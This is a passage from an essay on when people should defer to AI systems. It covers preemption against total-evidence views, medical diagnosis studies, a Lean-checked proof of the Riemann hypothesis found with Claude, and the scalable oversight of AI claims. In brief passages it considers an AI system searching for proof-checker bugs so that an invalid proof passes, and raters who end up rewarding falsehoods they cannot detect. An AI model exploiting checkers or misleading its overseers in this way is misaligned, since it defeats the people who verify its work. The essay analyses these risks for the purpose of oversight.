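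Some accounts also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would probably exclude AI. Rico Hauswald rejects this requirement. As Bell explains, Hauswald starts from the ways people already defer to sources other than AI that have no beliefs or do not testify, and revises the concept of authority to cover them. Lange goes further, arguing that AI systems already serve as authorities so plainly that we should give up any account that excludes them. This argument is too quick, since a critic could say that people rely on these systems only as instruments. Bell's complaint about AI-testimony also applies to Hauswald's definition, since a doctor who accepts it still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees with her.

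Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, denies that language models can be authorities. "Bullshit" is Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Mizrahi also argues that nothing can be an authority unless it can take responsibility or be held accountable. In reply, Hauswald's *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* questions whether indifference to truth rules out reliability. It doesn't seem to, since an atlas can be reliable despite being indifferent to the truth. A record of reliability can also take the place of accountability, just as it can take the place of the vouching that Sparrow and Flenady require.

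Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, object to the idea that people could be obliged to rely on an AI system because its predictions are highly accurate, and they deny that AI can have genuine expertise. But even if genuine expertise takes more than accuracy, a patient who only wants the right diagnosis could still do best by accepting the system's answer.

### Replacing one's own reasons

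Joseph Raz argued that the directives of a legitimate political authority replace the reasons people would otherwise weigh. For example, a driver who sees a police officer's signal to stop shouldn't weigh it against the fact that the road is empty. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her view, called preemptionism, an authority's verdict replaces my own reasons for and against a claim, so I shouldn't count those reasons even if I still remember them.

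The main argument for preemption appeals to the authority's track record. Suppose a pharmacy student and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 prescriptions are safe. The student is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. Their errors are independent, which means that the student is no more likely to be wrong about a prescription when the AI is wrong about it too. On average, we would expect these results:

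| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student right | 665 | 35 |
| Student wrong | 285 | 15 |

If the student always accepts the AI's verdict, she will be right about 950 prescriptions. If she follows her own judgment in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right about 825. Overruling the AI will make her less accurate unless she can pick out the disagreements in which she is likely to be right.

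Defenders of the total evidence view, including Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, hold that people should give an authority's verdict great weight but add it to their own reasons. The AI is right in 285 of the 320 cases (89%) where it and the student disagree, and both are right in 665 of the 680 cases (98%) where they agree. A student who weighs all the evidence properly will therefore believe the AI every time, just as a preemptionist would.

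They differ only in how confident they are. The preemptionist is 95% sure of each verdict, while the student who weighs everything is 98% sure of some and 89% sure of others. Both are well calibrated, but the second student knows more about where the mistakes are likely to be. If she calls a doctor whenever she is less than 90% sure, she will call about all 320 disagreements. The preemptionist will not call at all. (A preemptionist could treat disagreement as a reason to call but not as a reason for doubt, though it is hard to see why it would be one and not the other.)

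These figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose the student learned from the same faulty reference books as the AI, so that she repeats all its mistakes and makes others of her own. They would agree on 750 prescriptions and be right about 700 of them, or 93%. The AI would be right about all 250 on which they disagree. The student should then be more confident in the AI when she disagrees with it than when she agrees. So she can't weigh her own opinion correctly without some idea of how her mistakes are related to the AI's. If she has no idea, the preemptionist's flat 95% is a sensible figure.

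### When the two views give different verdicts

If a question has two possible answers and the student and the AI make errors independently, then when they disagree, the evidence as a whole favours the answer of whichever is more reliable on that question. The student should therefore overrule the AI only on questions where she is right more than 95% of the time. Her average is 70%, but she could still be that reliable on a particular question if she knows something decisive about it.

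Suppose a patient mentions that he takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that interferes with many medicines, and the record given to the AI doesn't list it. If the student is right in 99% of such cases and the AI keeps its usual accuracy, she will be right in about 84% of their disagreements. The AI would probably do worse than usual, since it lacks the crucial fact. Under strict preemption, she would still have to accept the AI's verdict.

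The preemptionist's best reply is that people are bad at recognising these cases. Suppose the student feels certain about 100 prescriptions. If she is as reliable as she feels, she will get 99 right by trusting herself, 4 more than the 95 she would get by deferring. But if she is overconfident and is right about only 80 of them, she will get 15 fewer right by trusting herself than by deferring. Never overruling the AI would protect her from that mistake.

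This is a good reason to be cautious about a mere feeling of certainty, but it has less force when she can point to a specific fact the AI didn't have. She can often avoid the choice by telling the AI about the herbal remedy and asking again.

Several less reliable judges together can outweigh a more reliable one. If four students, each right 70% of the time, all disagreed with the AI and everyone's errors were independent, the students would be right about 61% of the time. If each student had already replaced her own opinion with the AI's, nobody would have known that they disagreed.

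### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange defends a version of the total evidence view for AI. A user should withhold or revisit her deference to an AI authority if:

- the claim is outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it; or
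- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she should defer.

This view is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. A preemptionist could accept the first two conditions, because a biased or untested system may not be an authority on the question. She could also accept the third, since two authorities who disagree can't both replace her reasons. The views clearly differ only on the fourth condition, which gives the right result for the patient who takes St John's wort.

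In an ordinary disagreement between the student and the AI, none of Lange's conditions applies, so she would defer. He doesn't say how confident she should then be, although a difference in confidence is mainly what the total evidence view adds in such cases. His third condition also wouldn't cover the four students, because none of them is about as reliable as the AI.

Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need a record of sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks of its reliability, and some way for users to notice when they have reason not to defer. He thinks programs that read medical images come close if they have been through rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

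### Whether opacity makes preemption worse

Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system, largely because its users cannot see how it reaches its answers.

One objection to deferring is that an authority may have missed something that a layperson knows. Lange fears that users who are impressed by an AI's record will assume it has taken their reasons into account, and some probably do. But if a system is right 95% of the time, that figure already includes the cases in which it missed something. Deferring to it is therefore as accurate as its record shows, even when users can't see what it considered. With a chatbot, a user can also ask the same question in two fresh conversations, mention a detail such as a herbal remedy in only one, and compare the answers. The objection is more serious for a program that reads an X-ray and returns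 only a score.

Lange also takes from Lackey the objection that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities whose authorities they have learned to trust. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what people see without their noticing, and because it doesn't sound hesitant or unsure when it is wrong. These dangers are real, but they don't particularly support the total evidence view. If the same corrupt source supplied most of a person's own reasons, weighing those reasons won't help her much. She needs outside tests of the system, or a rival source that doesn't share its faults.

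The last objection is that people who practice preemption give up their own grounds for a belief and may get nothing in return. In Lange's example, a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it weighed most heavily. She could at least partly reconstruct a human colleague's reasoning from their shared training. The AI's opacity therefore makes the problem worse if she wants to understand the diagnosis, but not if she only wants it to be correct. Chatbots readily give reasons, though these may not be the ones that produced the answer.

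Opacity also causes a problem, which Lange doesn't discuss, for the total evidence view. Suppose a patient has a rash that makes his doctor doubt the AI's diagnosis. If the AI has already taken the rash into account, the doctor will count it twice by lowering her confidence in the diagnosis because of it. If the AI ignored the rash, she ought to lower her confidence. If she can't tell which happened, she can't properly combine her reasons with the AI's. So opacity makes both views harder to apply, and may even count in favour of preemption.

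### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system called MAI-DxO diagnosed cases much more accurately than doctors did. Its AI agents work like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 80% of fairly typical emergency department cases, while physicians were right in 47%. On 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, it scored 83%, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them.

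All the cases were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, explains how the difficult ones work. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary. A separate AI model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals further findings only when the doctor or AI asks for them. This is a better test than a multiple-choice exam because the doctor or AI has to work out what to ask.

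The scores don't show how often a doctor would be right when MAI-DxO was wrong. Imagine a doctor with the average score of 47% who considers 100 of the emergency cases. She could be right in anywhere from none to all of the 20 cases that MAI-DxO gets wrong. If their errors were independent, she would be right in about 9 of them. Even if she were right in all 20, MAI-DxO alone would be right in 53 others, so she should prefer its diagnosis when they disagree and she has nothing else to go on. But ignoring her opinion altogether could mean missing anywhere from 0 to 20 correct diagnoses in every 100 cases. Agreement between them would be very good evidence that the diagnosis was right, because if both were wrong they would usually name different diseases.

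The simulation also leaves out much of medicine. Real patients forget symptoms, play them down or describe them badly, and a doctor can see that someone is struggling to breathe without asking. As EconoTimes points out, the study didn't measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients, and it compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. Specialists would normally handle the most difficult cases, so the 36% is a poor guide to how well a hospital would do on those cases.

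The results also depend on the model MAI-DxO runs on. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying models and that the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that ran it on a different model couldn't assume the same accuracy.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a study of real cases by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave an OpenAI model the cases of patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. This makes it less likely that MAI-DxO's advantage is only a product of simulation, but the OpenAI model was a different system and wasn't responsible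 for the patients' care.

Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Until there are results, using the system to treat real patients is partly outside the domain where it has been validated, which is Lange's first reason for withholding deference. A doctor who disagrees with MAI-DxO today has good reason to reconsider her diagnosis and order another test, but not to stop thinking about the case herself.

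### How a novice could choose between AI systems

A patient who has no idea what is wrong with her has no opinion of her own to weigh, so preemption and the total evidence view have the same implications for her. She still has to decide whom to defer to. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Hauswald points out that people face the same problem with competing AI systems. Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

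The first kind of evidence is the arguments the experts give. Novices usually can't judge technical arguments directly, but Goldman thought they might notice that one expert always had an answer to the other's objections. This is weak evidence even with human experts, since some are better debaters than others. It is weaker still with chatbots, which can write a fluent case for either side of almost any question.

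A novice can also check whether other experts agree. Goldman warned that the number who agree is weak evidence by itself, because a guru's thousand followers add no support for his claim if they would repeat whatever he said. Agreement between two chatbots may likewise add no support if they learned from much of the same text. Agreement between a chatbot and a laboratory test is usually stronger evidence.

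Goldman's third kind of evidence is the judgment of people qualified to assess the experts, including the degrees and licences they award. The closest equivalents for AI are regulators' approvals and independent tests. Because an AI system's abilities are more uneven than a licensed doctor's, a patient should look for tests on questions like hers.

Novices can also look for interests and biases. Lange suggests that AI authorities may have fewer conflicts of interest than people because they operate without social or economic pressures. But the companies that train them do face economic pressure, and two sycophantic chatbots may agree with a patient only because she has told them her opinion.

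The last kind of evidence is the experts' track records. As Goldman pointed out, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse comes on the predicted day. Track records are the best evidence about AI systems because these systems are easy to test. For human experts, they are often the hardest evidence to get. Few patients know how often their doctor's diagnoses are correct, so patients rely heavily on licences and reputation.

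The woman with the two medicines can use this to choose between the pharmacist and the chatbot if they disagree. She probably can't find out how often either has been right about drug interactions. But the pharmacist has a licence, can look at her other prescriptions, and can explain what the chatbot got wrong. She should believe the pharmacist unless she knows that the chatbot has done well in tests on questions like hers.

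### Losing the ability to check

Deferring may be the best policy in each case but still do harm over many years. Lange worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who constantly defer to AI will lose the skills they need to challenge it. He doesn't measure this loss, but the example of the pharmacy student shows why it would matter. Suppose that after years of deferring, her accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The AI will now be right 95% of the time whether or not she agrees with it, so her opinion is no evidence of whether it is right. If doctors then start prescribing a new type of drug on which the AI is right only 60% of the time, she will no longer be able to do better than it, as she could have when her accuracy was 70%.

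She may not notice the decline. Lange cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which experts believe they still have expertise after AI has taken over the difficult work.

Lange thinks the total evidence view reduces this danger because users have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. That seems optimistic, because noticing such reasons takes skill and the view doesn't require users to keep that skill in practice. A student who follows Lange's rule can accept most of the AI's verdicts without working through the prescriptions herself.

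A better safeguard would be for her to write down her own verdict before she sees the AI's. She would then practise on every prescription, even if she later accepted the AI's answer. Her disagreements would also help the pharmacy find the AI's mistakes. If she were still 70% accurate, the pharmacy would find 35 of the AI's 50 errors by checking 320 disagreements. If she were only guessing, it would have to check 500 disagreements to find 25. But she would have to do all the work the AI was supposed to save her, and an employer may not want to pay for that.

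## Believing a proof that no human has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, which no human has read through. At five seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading it would take almost twelve years. The pharmacy student could have worked through any one prescription herself, but nobody could work through the whole proof. Even so, a day after its release, the people who know this kind of code best said they had full confidence in it.

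The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½. If they do, the count of primes below any given number stays very close to a known estimate.

Alpöge didn't publish a paper that explains the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and the length of his unreleased draft is unclear. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he first said it was over 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke, and that the draft is really 60,000 pages long.

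He released a formal proof, which a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. The idea goes back to David Hilbert, whose definition Nesterov (2026) quotes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof in Hilbert's sense is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the list already contains "A" and "if A, then B", the next line may be "B". A program can check this by comparing the form of the lines, whatever A and B are about. Published proofs skip most of these steps, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in Hilbert's form.

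Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that a proof follows Lean's rules, which are more elaborate than Hilbert's but just as mechanical to check. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that contains nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

### Four checks

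*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof on 21 November after four checks. The checks came from a blog post published eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

The first check is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. A natural way of writing this in Lean allows zero, which makes the formal statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

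People would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*, the theorem would be true and trivial, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

People can also assume that a Lean file covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Someone who heard that the paper "was checked in Lean" could easily think that Lean had checked the main result.

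Sometimes the statement being proved is also hard to read. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, the theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. Mathlib's version, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before Alpöge's release, so mathematicians had settled what the theorem should say before there was a proof to fit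 it to.

The second check is whether the code compiles. Lean stops with an error if a step doesn't follow or a file is missing, so this rules out code that only looks like a proof. Compiling can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until he could compile it on a bigger one. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same exported file.

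The third check is whether the code proves the vetted statement or only something that looks like it. A programmer can give a new definition a familiar name, and a reader could miss this in 17 million lines. So volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement.

The last check is whether the proof is valid. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file will still compile. An author could also add the conclusion as an axiom. To rule out both, Sutherland listed everything the theorem assumes and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

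The kernel could also have a bug. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers therefore recommend checking a proof with several programs, which are unlikely to share a bug if different people wrote them. But they all follow Lean's logic, so they could still share a flaw in it. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses both problems. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement if standard set theory is sound.

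All these checkers read an export of the proof that contained no code to run, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Sutherland also reports that an older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker ran out of its permitted steps on five of the 175,187 files, but those five passed when he raised the limit. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started again from Alpöge's files on different computers and found no errors.

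### Relying on the checkers instead of the AI

A mathematician who accepts the theorem relies on the experts who vetted the statement, on the checking programs and the computers that ran them, and on the people who reported the results. She also relies on the axioms, but so does almost everyone else in mathematics. She doesn't have to rely on Claude's honesty, because if Claude had guessed at a step, as models often do when they don't know an answer, the code would not have passed.

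The formula for revising probabilities shows why the checkers' acceptance is much stronger evidence than an AI system's good record. Suppose she thinks that only 1% of AI-written proofs of famous conjectures are valid. The checkers accept every valid proof and one invalid proof in 100,000. A proof they accept then has a 99.9% chance of being valid. With the chatbot that affirmed one falsehood in ten, the figure was at most about 9%.

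But a checker's error rate depends on what people, or AI systems, submit to it. A checker that almost never accepts an honest mistake could still accept a proof designed to exploit a bug. If an AI system searched for such a bug, the figure of one in 100,000 would be meaningless, and the system's honesty would matter again. Breitner considers this worry theoretical. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Checkers like con-leche reduce the danger most, because they contain no such bug if their own correctness proofs are sound.

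How much of this is testimony depends on who holds the belief. Alpöge's announcement was testimony, but it gave mathematicians a reason to run the checkers more than a reason to believe the theorem. Someone who runs a checker on her own computer forms an instrument-based belief. According to Sutherland, she needs about 50 GB of memory and can get con-leche's result in under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads. Most mathematicians will never do this. They believe the theorem because other people told them the checkers' results, so their belief rests on ordinary human testimony about an instrument.

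This testimony is unusually good because people at different institutions reported the same result, and anyone who doubts them can repeat the work. The identical export files are also strong evidence, because people who had made unrelated mistakes would be very unlikely to end up with the same 61 gigabytes of data. The evidence is a little less independent than it looks, because Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that wrote the proof. If Claude had misreported the results, both might have repeated the error. However, they published their logs or scripts, so other people can look for such an error.

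So the belief meets the looser version of the reductionist's condition, since it doesn't rest on Claude's own word. An anti-reductionist can also count the belief as justified, because she can take the mathematicians' word by default without deciding whether anyone may take Claude's.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a similar dispute about the computer-checked map-colouring proof that Burge discussed. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used it in 1976 to show that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.

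Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He thought that a traditional proof was convincing, could in principle be written out formally, and could be surveyed, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and see that it worked. Nobody could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko concluded that we do know the theorem, but partly by experiment, as we know facts in physics, because our grounds include evidence that the computer worked correctly.

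Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius named Simon gives them many proofs that they can follow, then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a result. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, but that we have better grounds for trusting computers.

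Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof helps us find out whether it is a proof, but isn't part of what makes it one. A list of valid steps doesn't stop being valid when it gets too long to read. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that experience had always played a part in mathematical proof. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly, and her grounds for thinking so are partly empirical.

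Teller seems right about what a proof is, but that doesn't settle Tymoczko's question, which was how we know the theorem. Detlefsen and Luker also concede a good deal to Tymoczko in their reply. If ordinary calculation depends on experience, the computer's work does too, and the two differ only in degree.

Burge, by contrast, compared relying on the program to relying on memory. If the comparison holds, even someone who has never tested the computer can know the theorem a priori.

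The later history of computer proofs supports checking them by machine, whichever account is right. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, which also depended on long computer calculations. Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that after four years a panel of 12 referees was 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales and others then spent about 20 work-years turning it into a formal proof that a computer could check, which resolved the remaining doubts.

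### A checker attached to an opaque source

Claude is opaque in a way that Appel and Haken's program was not, which is why Duede and Davey denied that a language model carries out our reasoning. But they also argued that attaching a proof checker to the model would let people gain a priori knowledge from it. Roughly, their argument is as follows:

1. A person can come to know a theorem a priori by checking that every step of a proof follows.
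2. A proof checker automates this kind of checking, and the people who build checkers understand the method.
3. So we may rely on the checker as we may rely on the map-colouring program, even for a proof too long to survey.
4. Where the proof came from doesn't matter, because the checker examines the proof itself.

Step 4 is very plausible. If a mathematician dreamed a proof and every step turned out to follow, nobody would reject it just because dreams are unreliable. In Tymoczko's story, Claude would be Simon, and the checker would let the Martians accept his theorems without relying on "Simon says".

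Step 3 is less secure. Burge allowed that a person loses her right to rely on a computer if she discovers a fault in it, and in 2026 people discovered faults in Lean's kernel. Developers fix the bugs they know about, but a string of discoveries is some reason to expect more. That looks like an undercutting defeater for an informed mathematician. However, several checkers agreed, many people repeated the runs, and one checker has a correctness proof of its own, and this evidence removes the defeater. Comparing checkers and repeating runs is what an experimental scientist would do with an instrument she didn't fully trust, which is close to what Tymoczko said.

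Most mathematicians also heard about the result from someone else, which on Burge's later view makes their warrant empirical. So Duede and Davey's conclusion applies at most to the people who ran a checker. Whether the warrant is empirical matters less than it seems to, because knowledge of the Riemann hypothesis is no less secure for being partly empirical. We can be more confident that several independent programs checked a proof correctly than that one tired referee did.

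### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In December 2026, Duede stressed a different side of the question. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written with De Toffoli, argues that mathematicians should want proofs they can understand and share. The two think proof has a special place in mathematics because it gives people reasons that don't depend on testimony. Mathematicians trust each other in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can still check them because they can understand them. De Toffoli and Duede think proofs have justified mathematical beliefs in this way for most of history.

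The two positions are compatible. People could know from a checker that a theorem is true even if the code it accepted lacked something that mathematicians want from a proof. But it is harder to accept that people need an intelligible proof to be justified in believing a theorem.

If "in principle" allows unlimited time, a mathematician could check the Lean proof alone too, since each of its steps is small and explicit. If it means within one career, many human proofs are also too much for one person to check. Few number theorists have personally checked everything that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on, yet they are justified in believing the theorem.

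A readable proof can also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo announced his own 940-page proof, written without AI. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis it was supposed to prove. Someone choosing between the two proofs on 21 November would have done much better to believe Alpöge's, even though nobody could read it.

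Intelligibility is still valuable for other reasons. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. The proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879 shows why correctness might not be necessary. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later, but people still learned a great deal from it, because Appel and Haken's successful proof developed Kempe's ideas.

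In the meantime, mathematicians who had relied on Kempe believed something true because of an argument that didn't work, much like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. A proof checker would have caught the error, though it could not have supplied Kempe's ideas. Knowing that a proof has been checked and found correct is therefore enough to justify believing the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede's case is stronger as an account of what mathematics is for besides establishing which theorems are true.

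### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

Someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis may only need to know that it is true. Mathematicians have long proved results of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then…". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be fast and correct if a generalised version of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge's code proves the original hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, Dirichlet L-functions. A programmer can now rely on results like Miller's without understanding the proof, much as a patient can rely on a correct diagnosis that nobody has explained to her.

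This leaves out most of what a number theorist wants. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

Some of the proof's structure is known. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)*, an online atlas, divides it into three stages. The first proves a limit on how far a weighted count of primes can stray in one direction over long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually push the count past that limit, so there can't be one. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left.

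The last two stages are fairly well understood, but the first is difficult. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft from 22 November, reduces the main inequality to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader can therefore understand why the inequality implies the hypothesis, but she still has to rely on the checkers for the inequality itself.

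Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems, which brings back the need to trust AI that Lean had removed. No proof checker can confirm that a page of English correctly explains 17 million lines of code. An expert can test the mathematics on the page, but if she accepts the guide's account of how the Lean proof works without checking it against the code, she is trusting an AI system or whoever checked its draft.

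Shorter proofs will help. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact version passed six kernels the next day. At five seconds a line, someone could read it in about 13 working days, though they could finish without understanding the argument.

Terence Tao had called for this kind of work before the proof appeared. In his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion". By this he meant explaining, refereeing and publishing results, and finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". He expected proofs to become abundant, whereas journals and prizes had developed when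 proofs were scarce. He called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and cover the interesting ones too quickly.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to ask authors for evidence that they understand their papers. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission for 2027 must include a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

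A video can't show that a proof is correct, since Kempe could no doubt have given a clear talk about his flawed one. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. But explaining an argument for several minutes is much harder than putting one's name on it, and if the explanation is muddled, viewers will know what to ask about. A formal proof can show that a result is correct, but not that its author understands it. Alpöge's code would have passed the kernels whether or not he could explain it, and he released it before he had mastered much of the mathematics it uses.

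## Overseeing AI claims that people cannot check

Suppose an official at a drug regulator has to decide whether doctors may prescribe two new drugs together. No patient has ever taken both. An AI system that has studied the drugs' chemistry and the records of earlier trials forecasts that the combination will seriously harm about one patient in 2,000. It judges that another trial would not be worth running, and it tells her that it read all 4,000 patient records before answering.

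A proof checker can't confirm these claims, because nobody can derive them from axioms. Years of prescriptions would show whether the forecast was right, but she has to decide now. If she follows the advice about the trial, no one will find out what the trial would have shown. Nobody watched the system read the records.

### Whether an overseer may trust by default

The official is an overseer, someone who decides on other people's behalf whether to rely on an AI system's claims. Employees who decide whether a model is safe to release are also overseers, and so are raters whose judgments developers use in training.

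Reductionists would require the official to have positive reasons for thinking the system reliable about claims like these. The woman with the two medicines could look up twenty answers in leaflets, but no leaflet covers this combination. The official's reasons would have to come from the system's record on other questions or from the way she examines its claims.

Anti-reductionists would say that an overseer may believe the system unless she has a reason for doubt. She probably has one, since she knows that AI systems make things up and that her question is obscure. But even without a reason for doubt, she shouldn't approve a claim by default, because being entitled to believe it doesn't put her in a position to vouch for it. An auditor may believe what a company's accountant tells him over lunch about its profits. If he signs the accounts for that reason, investors will think that two people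 have examined the figures when only one has.

Trusting an AI's claims by default does more damage in training than in ordinary use, because a rater who approves a false answer rewards the system for giving it, whereas a user who believes the answer leaves the system unchanged. A rater who accepts whatever she has no reason to doubt will reward every falsehood she can't detect.

An anti-reductionist can accept all this and still hold that ordinary users may trust AI systems by default. On Goldberg's account, people may rely on an instrument partly because they can expect others to have made and inspected it properly. The overseer is one of those others, so she can't rely on that expectation.

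Someone judging an AI system may take a pharmacologist's word about how the liver breaks down a drug, as long as she doesn't base her verdict on the word of the system itself. Evaluators inside AI companies are in much the same position.

### Letting people look into it

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let a weaker judge, such as a person, assess the work of a more capable AI system. The simplest method is to show someone the system's answer and let her question it or research the subject herself.

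This seemed to work in 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none were the most accurate. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

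That strategy can outscore both the person alone and the model alone, even if the person has no skill at spotting the model's mistakes. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model gets three-quarters right both on those 40 and on the other 60. If she guesses on the 60, she will score about 70 alone, while the model will score 75. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the rest, she will score 85. But a newer model that also knows the answers to her 40, and is no better on the other 60, would score 85 without her, and all 15 of its mistakes would be on questions where she copies it.

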